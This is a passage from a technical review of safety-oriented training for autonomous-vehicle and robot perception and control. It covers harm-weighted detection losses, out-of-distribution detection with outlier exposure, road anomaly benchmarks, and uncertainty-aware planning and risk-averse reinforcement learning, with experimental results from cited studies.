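|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 52.43% | 42.46% | 0.111% |
| With EC-IoU, k = 2 | 51.68% | 43.15% | 0.086% |
| With EC-IoU, k = 4 | 51.46% | 43.25% | 0.078% |

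The collision rate fell by nearly 30%, even though the planner's own loss stayed the same and general detection accuracy dropped by one percentage point. Part of the benefit could come from adding any overlap loss, since the experiments didn't include a version with ordinary IoU for comparison. The collision rate was lower at k = 4 than at k = 2, which suggests that the near-side weighting also contributed.

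The collisions in this experiment were overlaps computed on recorded scenes, not crashes in real or simulated driving. In *SparseDrive*, Sun, Lin and colleagues (2024) count a collision when the outline of the car, moved along its planned path through a recorded scene, overlaps the box of an obstacle. The recorded traffic does not react to the plan, and the car never has to cope with the results of its own earlier decisions. The recordings also contain few emergencies, so the EC-IoU result covers ordinary traffic, where collisions were already rare. In a closed-loop test full of vehicles on collision courses, the standard SparseDrive collided in 52.7% of runs, according to *CriticalScenes* (Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang, 2026).

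### Mistaking a car for a bus or for open road

EC-IoU addresses errors in an object's location, but a perception model can also misclassify the object. Networks that label every pixel usually train with cross-entropy, a loss equal to −log of the probability given to the true class. Suppose one network gives a car pixel a 60% chance of being car and a 40% chance of being bus, while another gives it 60% for car and 40% for road. Both have a loss of 0.51, although a planner would brake for a bus and drive over road.

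Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforced Wasserstein Training for Severity-Aware Semantic Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, replace cross-entropy with the Wasserstein distance. This is the lowest total cost of moving probability around until the prediction matches the truth, and the developer sets the cost of each move to the severity of that confusion. When the label names a single class, all the probability has to move there, so the loss becomes a simple sum:

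$$L = \sum_i s_i\, f(d_{i,j^*})$$

Here s_i is the predicted probability of class i, d_{i,j\*} is the severity of predicting i when the truth is j\*, and f is an increasing function such as the square. If mistaking a car for a bus has severity 1 and mistaking it for road has severity 10, and f leaves these values unchanged, the losses are 0.4 and 4. This loss is the expected cost from the cost matrix, used as a training penalty.

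On Cityscapes, a dataset of street images, the Wasserstein loss raised the IoU for people from 62.8% to 87.5% in a network called SegNet, and the mean over all classes from 57.0% to 68.0%. But a simpler method, which multiplies the loss for important classes whatever they are confused with, reached 84.1% and 65.7%. For this comparison, Liu and colleagues gave their method a matrix in which every mistake about a given class had the same severity, so the result gives little evidence about the value of separating bus from road. The Wasserstein loss had its clearest advantage on motorcycles, where it raised the IoU from 35.8% to 42.0%, while the simpler method cut it to 22.2%. Some unimportant classes may lose accuracy, and training with the Wasserstein loss alone took more than twice as long as with cross-entropy.

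They also tried to learn the severities in CARLA, a driving simulator. A driving agent earned a point for each step of smooth driving and lost up to ten for a crash. The method repeatedly recalculated the severity matrix from the distance between the network's internal features for each pair of classes. Crashes therefore affected the severities only indirectly, through those features, and the features for two classes could be far apart even if confusing the classes wasn't dangerous.

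The driving results are still encouraging. The agent covered 30.4 km between collisions with people, up from 12.6 km with cross-entropy, and in a town it had not trained in, the distance rose from 2.5 km to 7.8 km. With a separate driving system and another labelling network, the distance between collisions of any kind rose from 12.4 km to 20.7 km. Average speed also more than doubled, from 9.3 to 20.4 km/h, so the car was clearly not avoiding collisions by driving slowly. However, the two versions of this second system drove only 31.9 km and 47.5 km in total, which implies two or three collisions each, so the difference between them could easily be luck.

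### Choosing between a new loss, new weights and new data

Reweighting is the simplest change, because the developer keeps the same images and the same kind of loss. Lyssenko, Pimplikar and colleagues (2024), in *A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving*, raised each pedestrian's weight in the loss according to distance and the earliest possible time of collision. Among pedestrians within 20 metres who could be hit within 1.7 seconds, one detector's recall was 88.1% without this change and 90.6% with it, and another's was 91.8% without it and 95.0% with it. Overall precision changed by less than a percentage point in both.

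The test data contained only 159 such pedestrians, so the gains amount to about four more people found by one detector and five by the other. The weighting formula may limit these gains. For a pedestrian in the greatest danger, it multiplies the penalty by ten if the detector is 90% confident, by two at 50%, and by only 1.1 at 10%, so people the detector misses completely get almost no extra weight. Raising the weight of every pedestrian instead reduced recall for those in danger to 83.0% in the second detector.

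Weighting the loss can also lose its effect as training continues. *What Is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* found a clear effect early in training that later disappeared, unless the developer stopped training early or penalised large network parameters.

The effect of giving some errors more weight can fade during training, because a large network can eventually fit every training example, and the weights hardly matter once there are no errors left to reduce. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) therefore suggests leaving out some of the common examples instead. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports the same fading in a small repeat of the experiments.

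Removing examples still works at that stage because it changes what the network has to fit. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021), methods that weighted examples sometimes got worse over long training, while methods that removed examples from the larger groups held steady. These studies tested classifiers, not detectors on robots, so the effect may be weaker in a detector that never fits its training data perfectly. Lyssenko and colleagues trained for only about four passes through the data, which is few enough for weights to matter.

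New data is the better choice when dangerous situations are rare in the training set or missing from it, because no weighting can make up for images that aren't there. But creating that data takes more computing and manual work. Theocharous and colleagues turned ordinary recordings into realistic collision-course scenes, which took about 20 minutes of computing per usable scene, and they still had to inspect the images by eye.

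Extra images of nearby lorries should reduce errors in both directions, but they do not bias the model towards the nearer estimate when the distance remains uncertain. A new loss, such as EC-IoU, can add that bias. Changing the loss suits cases where the training set already covers the danger but the ordinary loss treats harmful and harmless errors alike. The two changes can also be combined, as in the aircraft test, although there the new loss added only four percentage points to the gain from the extra data.

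Before retraining the perception model, the developer should check that perception is the problem. In the closed-loop test where SparseDrive collided in 52.7% of runs, it detected the threatening vehicle in 93.5% of unobstructed views within 35 metres. When Theocharous and colleagues trained only the planner, using 100 of their generated scenarios and 100 ordinary scenes, collisions fell to 28.2%. They chose the training stage that did best on this same test, so the result somewhat overstates the improvement, but better detection could hardly have achieved as much. The same data barely helped UniAD, another driving network, whose collision rate fell from 66.7% to 65.2%.

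### When accuracy falls

Safety training lowered standard accuracy in some of these experiments and raised it in others, probably depending on how much room for improvement the model had. PGD and PETR gained accuracy from the EC-IoU loss, perhaps because their original losses did not measure overlap directly. SparseDrive uses one shared network to detect objects, map the road, predict traffic and plan a path, and its detection score fell as the emphasis on the near side grew.

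A model can also score lower because the measure penalises caution. Researchers often judge a planned path by its distance from the one a human driver took, so a car that gives a cyclist more room than the human did scores worse. After training on the collision-course scenes, SparseDrive's paths in ordinary traffic were on average 1.62 metres from the human's after three seconds, up from 0.95. But some of the decline in performance was real, because the share of those paths that ran into something at the three-second mark also rose, from 0.23% to 0.34%.

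## Training for inputs the robot has never seen

Weighting errors by their harm helps only with things that appear in the training data. A mattress on the road may not appear there, but an ordinary classifier will still give it one of the labels it has learned, often with high confidence. Most classifiers compute a raw score for each class and then apply softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials, so that the outputs add up to 1. If the only classes are road, car and person, and the mattress gets scores of 8, 3 and 2, softmax turns these into 99.1% road, 0.7% car and 0.2% person. Scores of −2, −7 and −8 would give the same percentages, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. The percentages therefore can't show that the mattress resembles none of the three classes.

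Pohland and Tomlin (2024), in *Competency-Aware Planning for Probabilistically Safe Navigation Under Perception Uncertainty*, point out that softmax estimates the probability that a label is right if the input is familiar. A safe estimate must also include the probability that it is familiar:

$$P(\text{label right}\mid x)\ \ge\ P(\text{label right}\mid x,\ \text{familiar})\times P(\text{familiar}\mid x)$$

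If the network is 99% sure that the mattress is road, but there is only a 10% chance that the image is familiar, the right-hand side is about 10%.

Penalizing the two errors unequally does not supply the missing factor. If failing to brake for a car or person is penalized 100 times as heavily as braking needlessly, the robot brakes when the combined probability of a car or person exceeds 0.99%. Here that probability is only 0.91%, so the robot drives on.

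*ILeSiA* (Vanc, Franzese and colleagues, 2024) tested how well known and new kinds of fault could be detected while a robot arm handled a peg and opened a small door. People labelled camera images from a few runs as safe or risky. An ordinary neural network trained on these labels was right in 90.5% to 93.9% of cases, depending on the task, on later runs with the same kinds of fault, such as a missing peg. It caught only 38 of 100 faults of new kinds, such as a human hand or tangled cables in view.

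A Gaussian process detected 85 of them. This statistical model gives each prediction a standard deviation, which grows as the input gets less like the training examples. Vanc and colleagues add the standard deviation to the predicted risk and stop the arm when the sum exceeds 0.5. For a hand unlike anything in training, the predicted risk tends towards 0, so the stop depends on the standard deviation. But the arm followed fixed paths under laboratory lighting, and the method first compressed each small grey image to 12 numbers. With more than 16, the uncertainty was high even for familiar images, so the method would be hard to apply to a busy street.

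### Where a warning can come from

Large perception networks need another source of warning, which can be an ensemble, several copies of a network that start from different random settings or train on different samples of the data. Training pushes the copies towards the same answers on familiar images but not on unfamiliar ones, so the spread of their predictions measures model uncertainty. For example, five copies estimating the time until a collision might predict 3.9, 4, 4, 4 and 4.1 seconds on a familiar image, and 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7 seconds on an unfamiliar one. The average is 4 seconds both times, but a robot could slow down in the second case because the predictions are more spread out.

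Dropout, the method Kendall and Gal use, approximates an ensemble with a single network, so it takes less compute to train but still needs many passes for every image. Neither method is reliable on unfamiliar inputs. McAllister, Kahn and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty*, argue that such models learn to handle only inputs like their training data, however much of it there is. On other inputs, the copies may all make the same mistake with high confidence.

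A density model estimates, from the image itself, how probable that image would be among the training images, and the robot treats improbable images as unfamiliar. This method can fail badly. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) trained a density model called PixelCNN++ on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The model usually rated photographs of house numbers as more probable than the animals and vehicles. In random pairs with one image of each kind, it ranked the house number as less familiar only 16% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

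Reconstruction models compress an image to a few numbers and then rebuild it from them. A model trained only on familiar images should rebuild unfamiliar ones poorly, so a large error can serve as a warning.

### Training on stand-ins

Hendrycks and colleagues proposed outlier exposure, which trains the classifier itself to be unsure about unfamiliar images. Since nobody has pictures of everything a robot might meet, the developer uses a large collection of unrelated images as stand-ins. With K classes, the training loss is

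$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{familiar}}\big[-\log p_{y}(x)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{stand-in}}\Big[-\tfrac{1}{K}\textstyle\sum_{j=1}^{K}\log p_j(x')\Big]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss, where p_y is the probability the network gives to the correct class. The second term, weighted by λ, is lowest when the network gives every class the same probability on a stand-in.

Suppose there are four classes and the network gives a familiar picture of a road a 97% probability of being road, for an ordinary loss of 0.03. If it also gives a stand-in picture of a sofa a 97% probability of being road, and 1% for each other class, the penalty is 3.46. If it gives the sofa 25% for each class, the penalty is 1.39. With λ = 0.5, the value Hendrycks and colleagues used for images, the total loss is 1.76 in the first case and 0.72 in the second. Training therefore pushes the network to spread its probabilities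 evenly for the sofa while still giving the correct class a high probability for the road. In use, the robot treats an image as unfamiliar when the highest probability is low.

The usual test sets the alarm to catch 95% of unfamiliar images and then counts how many familiar ones also set it off. Hendrycks and colleagues tested on kinds of images that were not among the stand-ins:

| Familiar images | Wrongly flagged, ordinary training | Wrongly flagged, outlier exposure |
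|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 6.3% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 34.9% | 9.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 62.7% | 38.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | 66.3% | 14.0% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 63.5% | 28.2% |

They chose λ so that the effect on ordinary accuracy was negligible. Exposure to stand-ins also raised the density model's 16% to 76%.

The choice of stand-ins for unfamiliar inputs made a large difference. When Hendrycks and colleagues used familiar images with added noise, the network memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting anything else. A network wrongly flagged 37% of familiar CIFAR-10 images when the stand-ins came from a generative network, compared with 12% when they were real photographs and 32% when there were none. Using stand-ins from more classes raised a summary detection score from 78.5% with ten classes to 85.1% with 30, but only to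 85.3% with 50.

### Lost cargo on the road

*Entropy Maximization and Meta Classification for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation* (Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk, 2020) applied the same idea to every pixel of a street scene. Its alarm uses entropy, which measures how evenly the probabilities are spread. In the sofa example, the confident answer has 12% of the maximum entropy and the even one has 100%.

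They started with DeepLabv3+, a network already trained to label the street images in Cityscapes. From COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, they removed all pictures containing people, cars or anything else that Cityscapes has a class for. They then trained the network for four more passes through the 2,975 Cityscapes images, mixing in 297 random pictures from the remaining COCO set on each pass. The loss term for these stand-in pictures had a weight of 0.9, and the ordinary loss had a weight of 0.1. They repeated the experiment on a weaker network, DualGCN, with a weight of 0.25 on the stand-in term.

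The tests used LostAndFound, which has 1,203 images of small obstacles on roads, and 30 Fishyscapes images with unfamiliar objects pasted into street scenes. The table shows the share of normal pixels wrongly flagged when the alarm catches 95% of unfamiliar pixels. The last column shows mean IoU, the standard measure of labelling accuracy, on ordinary Cityscapes scenes.

| Network and signal | LostAndFound | Fishyscapes | Accuracy on normal scenes |
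|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3+, entropy | 35% | 18% | 0.90 |
| DeepLabv3+, dropout | 21% | 23% | 0.88 |
| DeepLabv3+, entropy after stand-ins | 9% | 5% | 0.89 |
| DualGCN, entropy | 30% | 46% | 0.80 |
| DualGCN, entropy after stand-ins | 12% | 21% | 0.76 |

Training on stand-ins for unseen inputs cut false alarms by more than half in every comparison, but it lowered accuracy by one percentage point in the stronger network and four in the weaker one. Dropout did better than plain entropy on one dataset and worse on the other.

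The gain looks smaller when measured in whole objects. With the alarm threshold set at 30% of maximum entropy, the retrained network missed 191 objects on LostAndFound and raised 8,068 false alarms, nearly seven per image. Chan and colleagues added a simple statistical filter that accepts or rejects each flagged region based on its size, shape and uncertainty. The filter cut false alarms to 290 but raised misses to 308, for a total of 598 errors, 52% below the best result for the original network without a filter. But with the same filter and threshold, the original network made 714 errors, so retraining reduced errors by only 16%, and the retrained network missed six more objects than the original. The filter also learned from labelled obstacles in the same dataset, and a developer may not have such labels for a new route.

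Outlier exposure may also reduce accuracy more than tests on normal scenes show. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) tested a CIFAR-10 classifier on images of the same ten classes with changed appearance. Outlier exposure lowered its accuracy on these images by more than 10%. A robot faces this kind of change whenever it sees a person in fog. Training it to be unsure about strange images could make it more likely to flag the person as unfamiliar and less likely to recognise them as a person.

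### A new wall colour and a traffic cone

A robot that became cautious at every unfamiliar image would be of little use in a new building, where most things look different but few are dangerous. McAllister and colleagues designed a method whose uncertainty estimate is meant to rise for an unfamiliar obstacle but stay low for a new wall colour. The method generates several familiar-looking versions of each camera image and checks whether they all lead to the same prediction.

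The redrawing uses a variational autoencoder, a model that compresses an image into a range of possible values instead of one fixed set. The method samples from this range several times and turns each sample back into an image. Because the autoencoder was trained only on familiar scenes, the redrawn images look like those scenes. A second network then predicts from each one how soon the robot will crash if it steers as planned. A wall in a new colour is redrawn in various familiar colours but in the same place, so the predictions agree. A traffic cone has no familiar equivalent, so the redrawn images may show different things where it stands, and the predictions differ.

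The robot asks a person for help when

$$\mu - \beta\sigma < 2\ \text{seconds},$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the predicted times to collision, and a larger β makes it more cautious. Take β = 1 and the two sets of five predictions given earlier, which both average 4 seconds. The first has a standard deviation of less than 0.1, so the robot carries on. The second has a standard deviation of 2.3, which brings the result down to 1.7, so the robot asks for help.

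McAllister and colleagues first tested this on a simulated car. Redrawing improved every prediction method when walls and floors had new textures. With new traffic cones, it helped at least at the settings where the car mostly drove itself. They then used recordings from a real remote-controlled car, training on 53,018 short motions in one building and testing on 29,138 in another with different corridors, floors and walls. The table shows the percentage of crashes averted when the robot drives itself for a given share of the time:

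| Method | 50% of the time | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 85.3 | 73.9 | 50.7 |
| Single network, redrawn images | 87.5 | 76.1 | 50.8 |
| Dropout | 82.0 | 74.9 | 56.8 |
| Dropout, redrawn images | 88.9 | 79.1 | 56.6 |
| Ensemble | 89.6 | 81.7 | 65.2 |
| Ensemble, redrawn images | 91.4 | 83.0 | 64.0 |
| Unfamiliarity of the image alone | 23.6 | 13.3 | 7.6 |

Redrawing helped when the robot could ask for help often, but the benefit disappeared at 90% autonomy, the setting closest to how a working robot would operate. At that level, replacing the single network with an ensemble raised the share of averted crashes from 50.7% to 65.2%. The method in the last row, which uses the autoencoder as a density model, did worse than chance. A robot that asked for help at random half of the time should avert about half of its crashes, but this one averted 23.6%. This may be because the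 view just before a crash is often a plain wall, which is easy to reproduce with the autoencoder.

These percentages are calculated as if every request for help prevents the crash. The real-car test also mostly covered new surroundings, and the only evidence on new kinds of obstacle comes from the simulation with cones. Redrawing could also remove an obstacle from the image. Vanc and colleagues' simpler autoencoder once rebuilt a scene without its peg. This only caused a false alarm in their system, but if every redrawn image left out a real obstacle, McAllister's robot would have high confidence that the way was clear.

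### When unfamiliarity matters

Sinha and colleagues argue that developers should judge unfamiliar inputs by their effect on the whole robot. In their example, a delivery drone that fails to detect a distant bird of an unfamiliar breed will probably be fine, but one that fails to detect a nearby tree may crash. They therefore want uncertainty measures that account for how a perception error affects the robot's planning and the outcome, and that use information from its other sensors.

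It also matters whether errors repeat from one image to the next. Suppose a perception model misses a person in 10% of images, and the drone is in danger only after five misses in a row. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing the person in five given consecutive images would be 1 in 100,000. But a model trained on daytime images and flown at night may miss the same person in image after image. The drone also needs a safe way to respond to an alarm, and landing isn't safe if it is above a busy road.

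Pohland and Tomlin's experiment supports this view. A simulated lunar vehicle had to drive past astronauts, ladders and other equipment that were absent from its training images. They ran 50 trials with each version of the controller. With no warning signal, the vehicle collided in 70% of trials and reached its goal in 62%, sometimes doing both. The first warning system used a reconstruction model to score the whole image, and made the vehicle back up and turn whenever the score was poor. Collisions fell to 4%, but the vehicle reached its goal in only 10% of trials. The best version also mapped which parts of the image were unfamiliar and rejected only the paths that crossed them. It reached the goal every time, and collisions stayed at 4%. The remaining collisions had several causes, one of which was that the vehicle had no memory of obstacles that had left the camera's view.

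However, deciding which unfamiliar things matter also requires a model. McAllister's collision predictor learned which features matter from one building, so it might ignore a glass door if that building had none. Pohland and Tomlin avoid this by treating every unfamiliar region in the vehicle's path as an obstacle. That works on the moon's empty surface, but a robot on a pavement would have to steer around harmless things, such as oddly shaped puddles.

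### Do stand-ins need to resemble the real thing?

The main objection to outlier exposure is that training on stand-in outliers, such as photographs of sofas, may not prepare a robot for what it meets in use. *GAFD-CC* (2025) argues that the method depends on how representative the stand-ins are and may favour the types of outlier used in training. *AP-OOD* (2026) accepts that fully representative outliers are hard to find, which is why developers use large and varied collections instead.

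Stand-ins do not always have to closely resemble the test inputs. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a house-number classifier with natural photographs as stand-ins, and it could then pick out icons and emojis. The share of house numbers it wrongly flagged in that test fell from 11.4% to 0.3%. Chan and colleagues took their stand-ins from a different dataset than their test objects, although some were similar, such as cats in one and dogs in the other. They found that earlier methods that used the unlabelled objects in Cityscapes as stand-ins failed on new datasets because those objects were too much alike.

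Other results are less encouraging. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) found that stand-ins helped greatly when the network responded to them much as it did to the test outliers, but that this similarity was weaker in large-scale tests. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, outlier exposure improved results on most detection tests but not on the one with handwritten digits, which look very different from natural photographs. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) used 100 classes from the image collection ImageNet as familiar images and 800 others as stand-ins. Even with that much variety, an alarm that caught 95% of outliers also flagged 69% of familiar images.

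No choice of stand-ins can guarantee reliable detection in every setting. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) studied detectors that learn from familiar examples alone and proved that detection is not learnable in general if familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap, and that it can remain unlearnable even if they don't. They conclude that developers should not expect one method to work everywhere.

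In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) showed that a system can learn to tell unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones if there is a gap of known size between them. For example, a robot might measure only the height of objects on a pavement and have seen harmless ones of 2, 4 and 5 cm. If every unfamiliar object differs in height from every familiar one by more than 3 cm, the robot can accept anything up to 8 cm and flag the rest. No unfamiliar object will get through, and false alarms will become rare as the robot sees more examples. Without the gap, an unfamiliar object could be 4.5 cm tall, and no number of examples would rule that out.

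These proofs don't apply directly to outlier exposure, because they assume that training includes no outliers. Stand-in outliers add information about where unfamiliar inputs might lie, but that information can be wrong. The gap is also plausible only for some hazards, such as a cow on a motorway, which looks very different from an ordinary road scene. It isn't plausible for a grey plank on grey asphalt, because the plank barely changes how the scene looks.

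### What road benchmarks measure

Recent scores on road anomalies are much better than those from 2020. *Training-Free Out-Of-Distribution Segmentation With Foundation Models* (2025) lists OodDINO as the best method on RoadAnomaly, a set of 60 images. OodDINO wrongly flagged 2.1% of normal pixels while detecting 95% of anomalous pixels. Training on outliers does not explain the whole ranking. The cDNP method, which needed no extra training, wrongly flagged 9.8%, less than two outlier-exposure methods, Mask2Anomaly (13.5%) and a version of RPL (17.7%).

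Small differences between published scores mean little, because the same detector can score differently in different papers. That table lists an average precision of 90.3% on RoadAnomaly for another detector, RbA, while *ClimaOoD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports 78.3% for RbA before any training on that paper's own data.

Developers often make stand-ins by pasting objects from other photographs into street scenes, where the lighting and scale look wrong. Liu and colleagues also tested whether more realistic stand-ins help. They generated 10,230 images with 93 types of object at plausible sizes and positions, in clear weather, rain, fog, snow and darkness. Training on these images raised average precision by 3.25% across four detectors. RbA's rate of wrongly flagged pixels on one Fishyscapes test fell only slightly, from 3.97% to 3.52%.

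Bad weather made detection harder. Liu and colleagues ran the original detectors on 1,200 of the generated images, and the detectors wrongly flagged an average of 7.8% of normal pixels in clear conditions and 11.0% in adverse ones. Precision dropped most in tunnels and at night. The images were synthetic, so the size of the drop on real roads could differ.

The older benchmarks contain few such conditions and leave out other difficulties. *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (2026) notes that the standard scores count only pixels on the road and pavement. A detector loses no points for also flagging trees, shop fronts and the sky, although a robot that reacts to the full image would keep stopping. According to *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), Fishyscapes also appears to leave out images whose anomalies are bicycles or children, probably because street-scene networks already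 have classes for them. A good Fishyscapes score is therefore no evidence that the detector would flag a child whom the network fails to recognise. To test that, a developer would need images from the robot's own routes, at night and in rain, with labels on the people it missed.

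## Making the robot's actions cautious when it is unsure

An uncertainty estimate makes a robot safer only if it changes what the robot does. McAllister's car responded to uncertainty by asking a person for help, and Pohland and Tomlin's lunar vehicle steered around unfamiliar regions. A robot can also become more cautious gradually, for example by halving its speed as it approaches something it can't identify. Engineers have two main ways to produce such behaviour. They can add a penalty for uncertainty to the planner, which then picks slower or wider paths, or they can train the policy, the learned rule that chooses the robot's actions, to do well in its worst runs as well as on average.

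### A penalty that grows with speed

A robot can learn to avoid obstacles by bumping into them, provided the bumps are gentle. Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, built a planner that slows down when its collision forecasts are uncertain. A network takes a camera image and a planned series of movements and produces a score f, which is high if a collision is likely. The logistic function L(y) = 1/(1 + e^−y) turns the score into a probability. Several copies of the network, combined with dropout, give slightly different scores, and the planner raises the collision probability according to their spread:

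$$\tilde P = L\big(\text{mean}(f) + \lambda\,\text{std}(f)\big)$$

It then minimises

$$\text{task cost} + \tilde P \times c\,v^2,$$

where v is the speed, c is the weight given to collisions and λ sets how cautious the robot is. The squared speed makes a fast crash much more expensive than a slow one.

Kahn and colleagues add the standard deviation to the score, before the logistic function, because large differences in score become small differences in probability near 0. Suppose three copies give scores of −10, −7 and −4. These correspond to probabilities of 0.005%, 0.09% and 1.8%, which all look safe. But the scores have a standard deviation of 2.4, so with λ = 2 the adjusted probability is about 11%.

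The effect on speed is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose the mean score is −3, λ is 2, and the robot would like to travel at 1.6 metres per second. If its total cost is (v − 1.6)² + 4P̃v², the cheapest speed is v = 1.6/(1 + 4P̃):

| Standard deviation of the score | Adjusted collision probability | Cheapest speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 1.35 m/s |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.77 m/s |
| 2.5 | 0.88 | 0.35 m/s |

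The mean score is the same in all three rows, so the robot slows down only because the networks disagree. A collision at 0.35 m/s has about a fourteenth of the energy of one at 1.35 m/s. The collision also becomes a training example. As the networks learn from it, they should agree more, and the robot can speed up.

An unsure robot can turn as well as slow down. In the drone experiments, the planner compared 190 straight paths at various angles and speeds and chose the one with the best score. The drone flew the first step of that path, and the planner then repeated the comparison with the next image. The drone could therefore turn towards a path on which the networks' predictions agreed.

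### Tests on a drone and a model car

Kahn and colleagues trained a simulated drone to fly forward past a cylinder at 0.5 m/s, using greyscale images of 16 by 16 pixels. They trained it five times at each setting. With λ = 0, the drone came close to the target speed by the end of training but crashed at high speed along the way. Higher values of λ made the crashes slower and less frequent. When λ was too high, the drone learned more slowly and never reached the target speed.

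Any penalty on speed might have had this effect, even one unrelated to what the drone could see. To check, Kahn and colleagues replaced the uncertainty term with a constant. In the example above, adding a constant of 2 would hold the robot to 0.77 m/s on every path with a mean score of −3, however familiar the surroundings. In the experiment, constants of 0.1, 1 and 10 worsened the drone's task performance without making training safer. A constant of 100 made training much safer but greatly reduced the drone's progress. With a constant that large, the adjusted probability is close to 1 for almost any path, so the planner probably could not tell clear paths from blocked ones. With no uncertainty term, increasing the weight on collisions did not reduce crashes.

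This comparison is the strongest evidence in the study. Like comparing perception models at equal false-alarm rates, it separates caution in the right places from caution everywhere.

The tests on real machines were smaller. A Parrot Bebop 2 drone learned to fly around one obstacle at a target speed of 1.6 m/s, starting from six flights by a human pilot, two of which were crashes. The pilot took over whenever a crash was imminent, and each intervention counted as a collision in training. Over five training runs per setting, the drone had substantially fewer collisions with λ = 2 than with λ = 0, especially at high speed, but it was still slower at the end of training.

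In an experiment with a model car, each training run lasted about 15 minutes. The car had 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 m/s with the uncertainty penalty than without it, but each setting had only two training runs, so the difference could easily be chance. By the end, both versions completed almost 70% of their drives without a collision, at similar speeds.

Kahn and colleagues offer two explanations for the real drone's slow finish. The first is that the uncertainty estimates may have been too pessimistic, which would keep a robot "perpetually scared". The estimates were also rougher than in simulation, because the real drone had to make decisions in real time and so used five copies of the network instead of 50. The second explanation is that the planner does not deliberately look for better strategies, so a drone that avoids every uncertain path never collects the experience that would make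 those paths less uncertain.

All the crashes in these comparisons happened while the robots were learning. The study is therefore evidence that the penalty makes training safer, but it didn't test how a trained robot responds to a new kind of obstacle.

### Learning from the worst outcomes

Kahn's planner planned only one to two seconds ahead. Some dangers take longer to develop, as when a robot enters a narrow passage that a forklift is about to block. Reinforcement learning can account for such delayed consequences. It trains a policy by trial and error to earn a high return, which is the total reward over a run, usually with later rewards given less weight. In many versions, a second network called the critic predicts the return that will follow an action, and training shifts the policy towards actions with higher predicted returns.

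A distributional critic predicts a probability for each possible range of returns, whereas an ordinary critic predicts only the average return. After every step, training moves the distributional critic's prediction towards the distribution it predicts for the next state, with each return discounted and added to the reward just received. The policy can then maximise the CVaR of the return instead of its mean. Since high returns are good, the tail is now the lowest fraction q of returns.

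Suppose a car approaches a bend. At full speed, it has a 95% chance of a return of 10 and a 5% chance of rolling over and returning −20. At a lower speed, it always gets 7. Full speed has the better average, 8.5. But half of the worst tenth of full-speed runs are rollovers and half are successes, so the average over that tenth, the CVaR at q = 0.1, is −5. The lower speed's CVaR is 7, so a policy trained to maximize CVaR slows down.

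This accounts for the bad outcomes that a critic predicts. To include model uncertainty, *RACER* (Stachowicz and Levine, 2024) trains several critics and pools their distributions. Suppose four critics out of five predict a certain return of 10, while the fifth predicts an even chance of 10 or −20. The pooled distribution then has a 10% chance of −20, so its CVaR at q = 0.1 is −20. Averaging the critics' separate CVaRs would give 4. The paper proves that pooling never gives a higher CVaR than averaging, so disagreement between critics about the worst outcomes can lower an action's value.

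RACER also has a speed limit that starts low and rises only when going faster improves the pooled CVaR. For speeds above the current limit, RACER trains its critics to spread their predictions widely. This resembles outlier exposure, with untried speeds in place of unfamiliar pictures.

### A rally car that crashed less and drove faster

Stachowicz and Levine tested RACER on a tenth-scale car that learned to drive a figure-eight course outdoors in about 20 minutes. They compared it with a similar system that used soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard method that maximises average return.

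| Method | Failures in training | Failures above 2 m/s | Final lap time | Final speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 4 | 2 | 5.9 s | 2.92 m/s |
| RACER | 2 | 0 | 5.2 s | 3.32 m/s |

A difference of two failures is weak evidence by itself. The simulations are more convincing because they average five training runs of 250,000 steps each. The failures here are rollovers, and the speeds, in metres per second, are those at the end of training:

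| Method | Rollovers, flat ground | Speed, flat | Rollovers, bumpy ground | Speed, bumpy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 287 | 5.87 | 363 | 4.23 |
| SAC with a constraint on failures | 273 | 5.93 | 315 | 4.24 |
| RACER | 69 | 6.81 | 100 | 4.59 |
| RACER without model uncertainty | 122 | 6.10 | 165 | 4.60 |
| RACER without speed limits | 108 | 6.92 | 152 | 4.67 |

RACER cut rollovers by about three quarters on both kinds of ground and ended up faster than SAC. Without the model uncertainty or the speed limits, it had at least 50% more rollovers. The speed limits mainly prevented early failures and did not raise the final speed.

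An older method that also trains on CVaR did badly, with 253 rollovers on flat ground and 445 on bumpy ground. It models the return as a single bell curve, which cannot represent a small, separate cluster of very low returns from crashes. In one simulated rollover, only one of RACER's critics predicted the danger. The mean of the critics' pooled distribution stayed high, but its CVaR dropped sharply.

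Stachowicz and Levine suspect that crashes also interfere with learning. If fewer runs end in a crash, the critic can use more of its capacity to predict ordinary driving accurately. This benefit may depend on the task, because a rollover ends the run and the car receives no further reward. A delivery robot that passes too close to a child may lose no time, so extra caution is more likely to slow it down.

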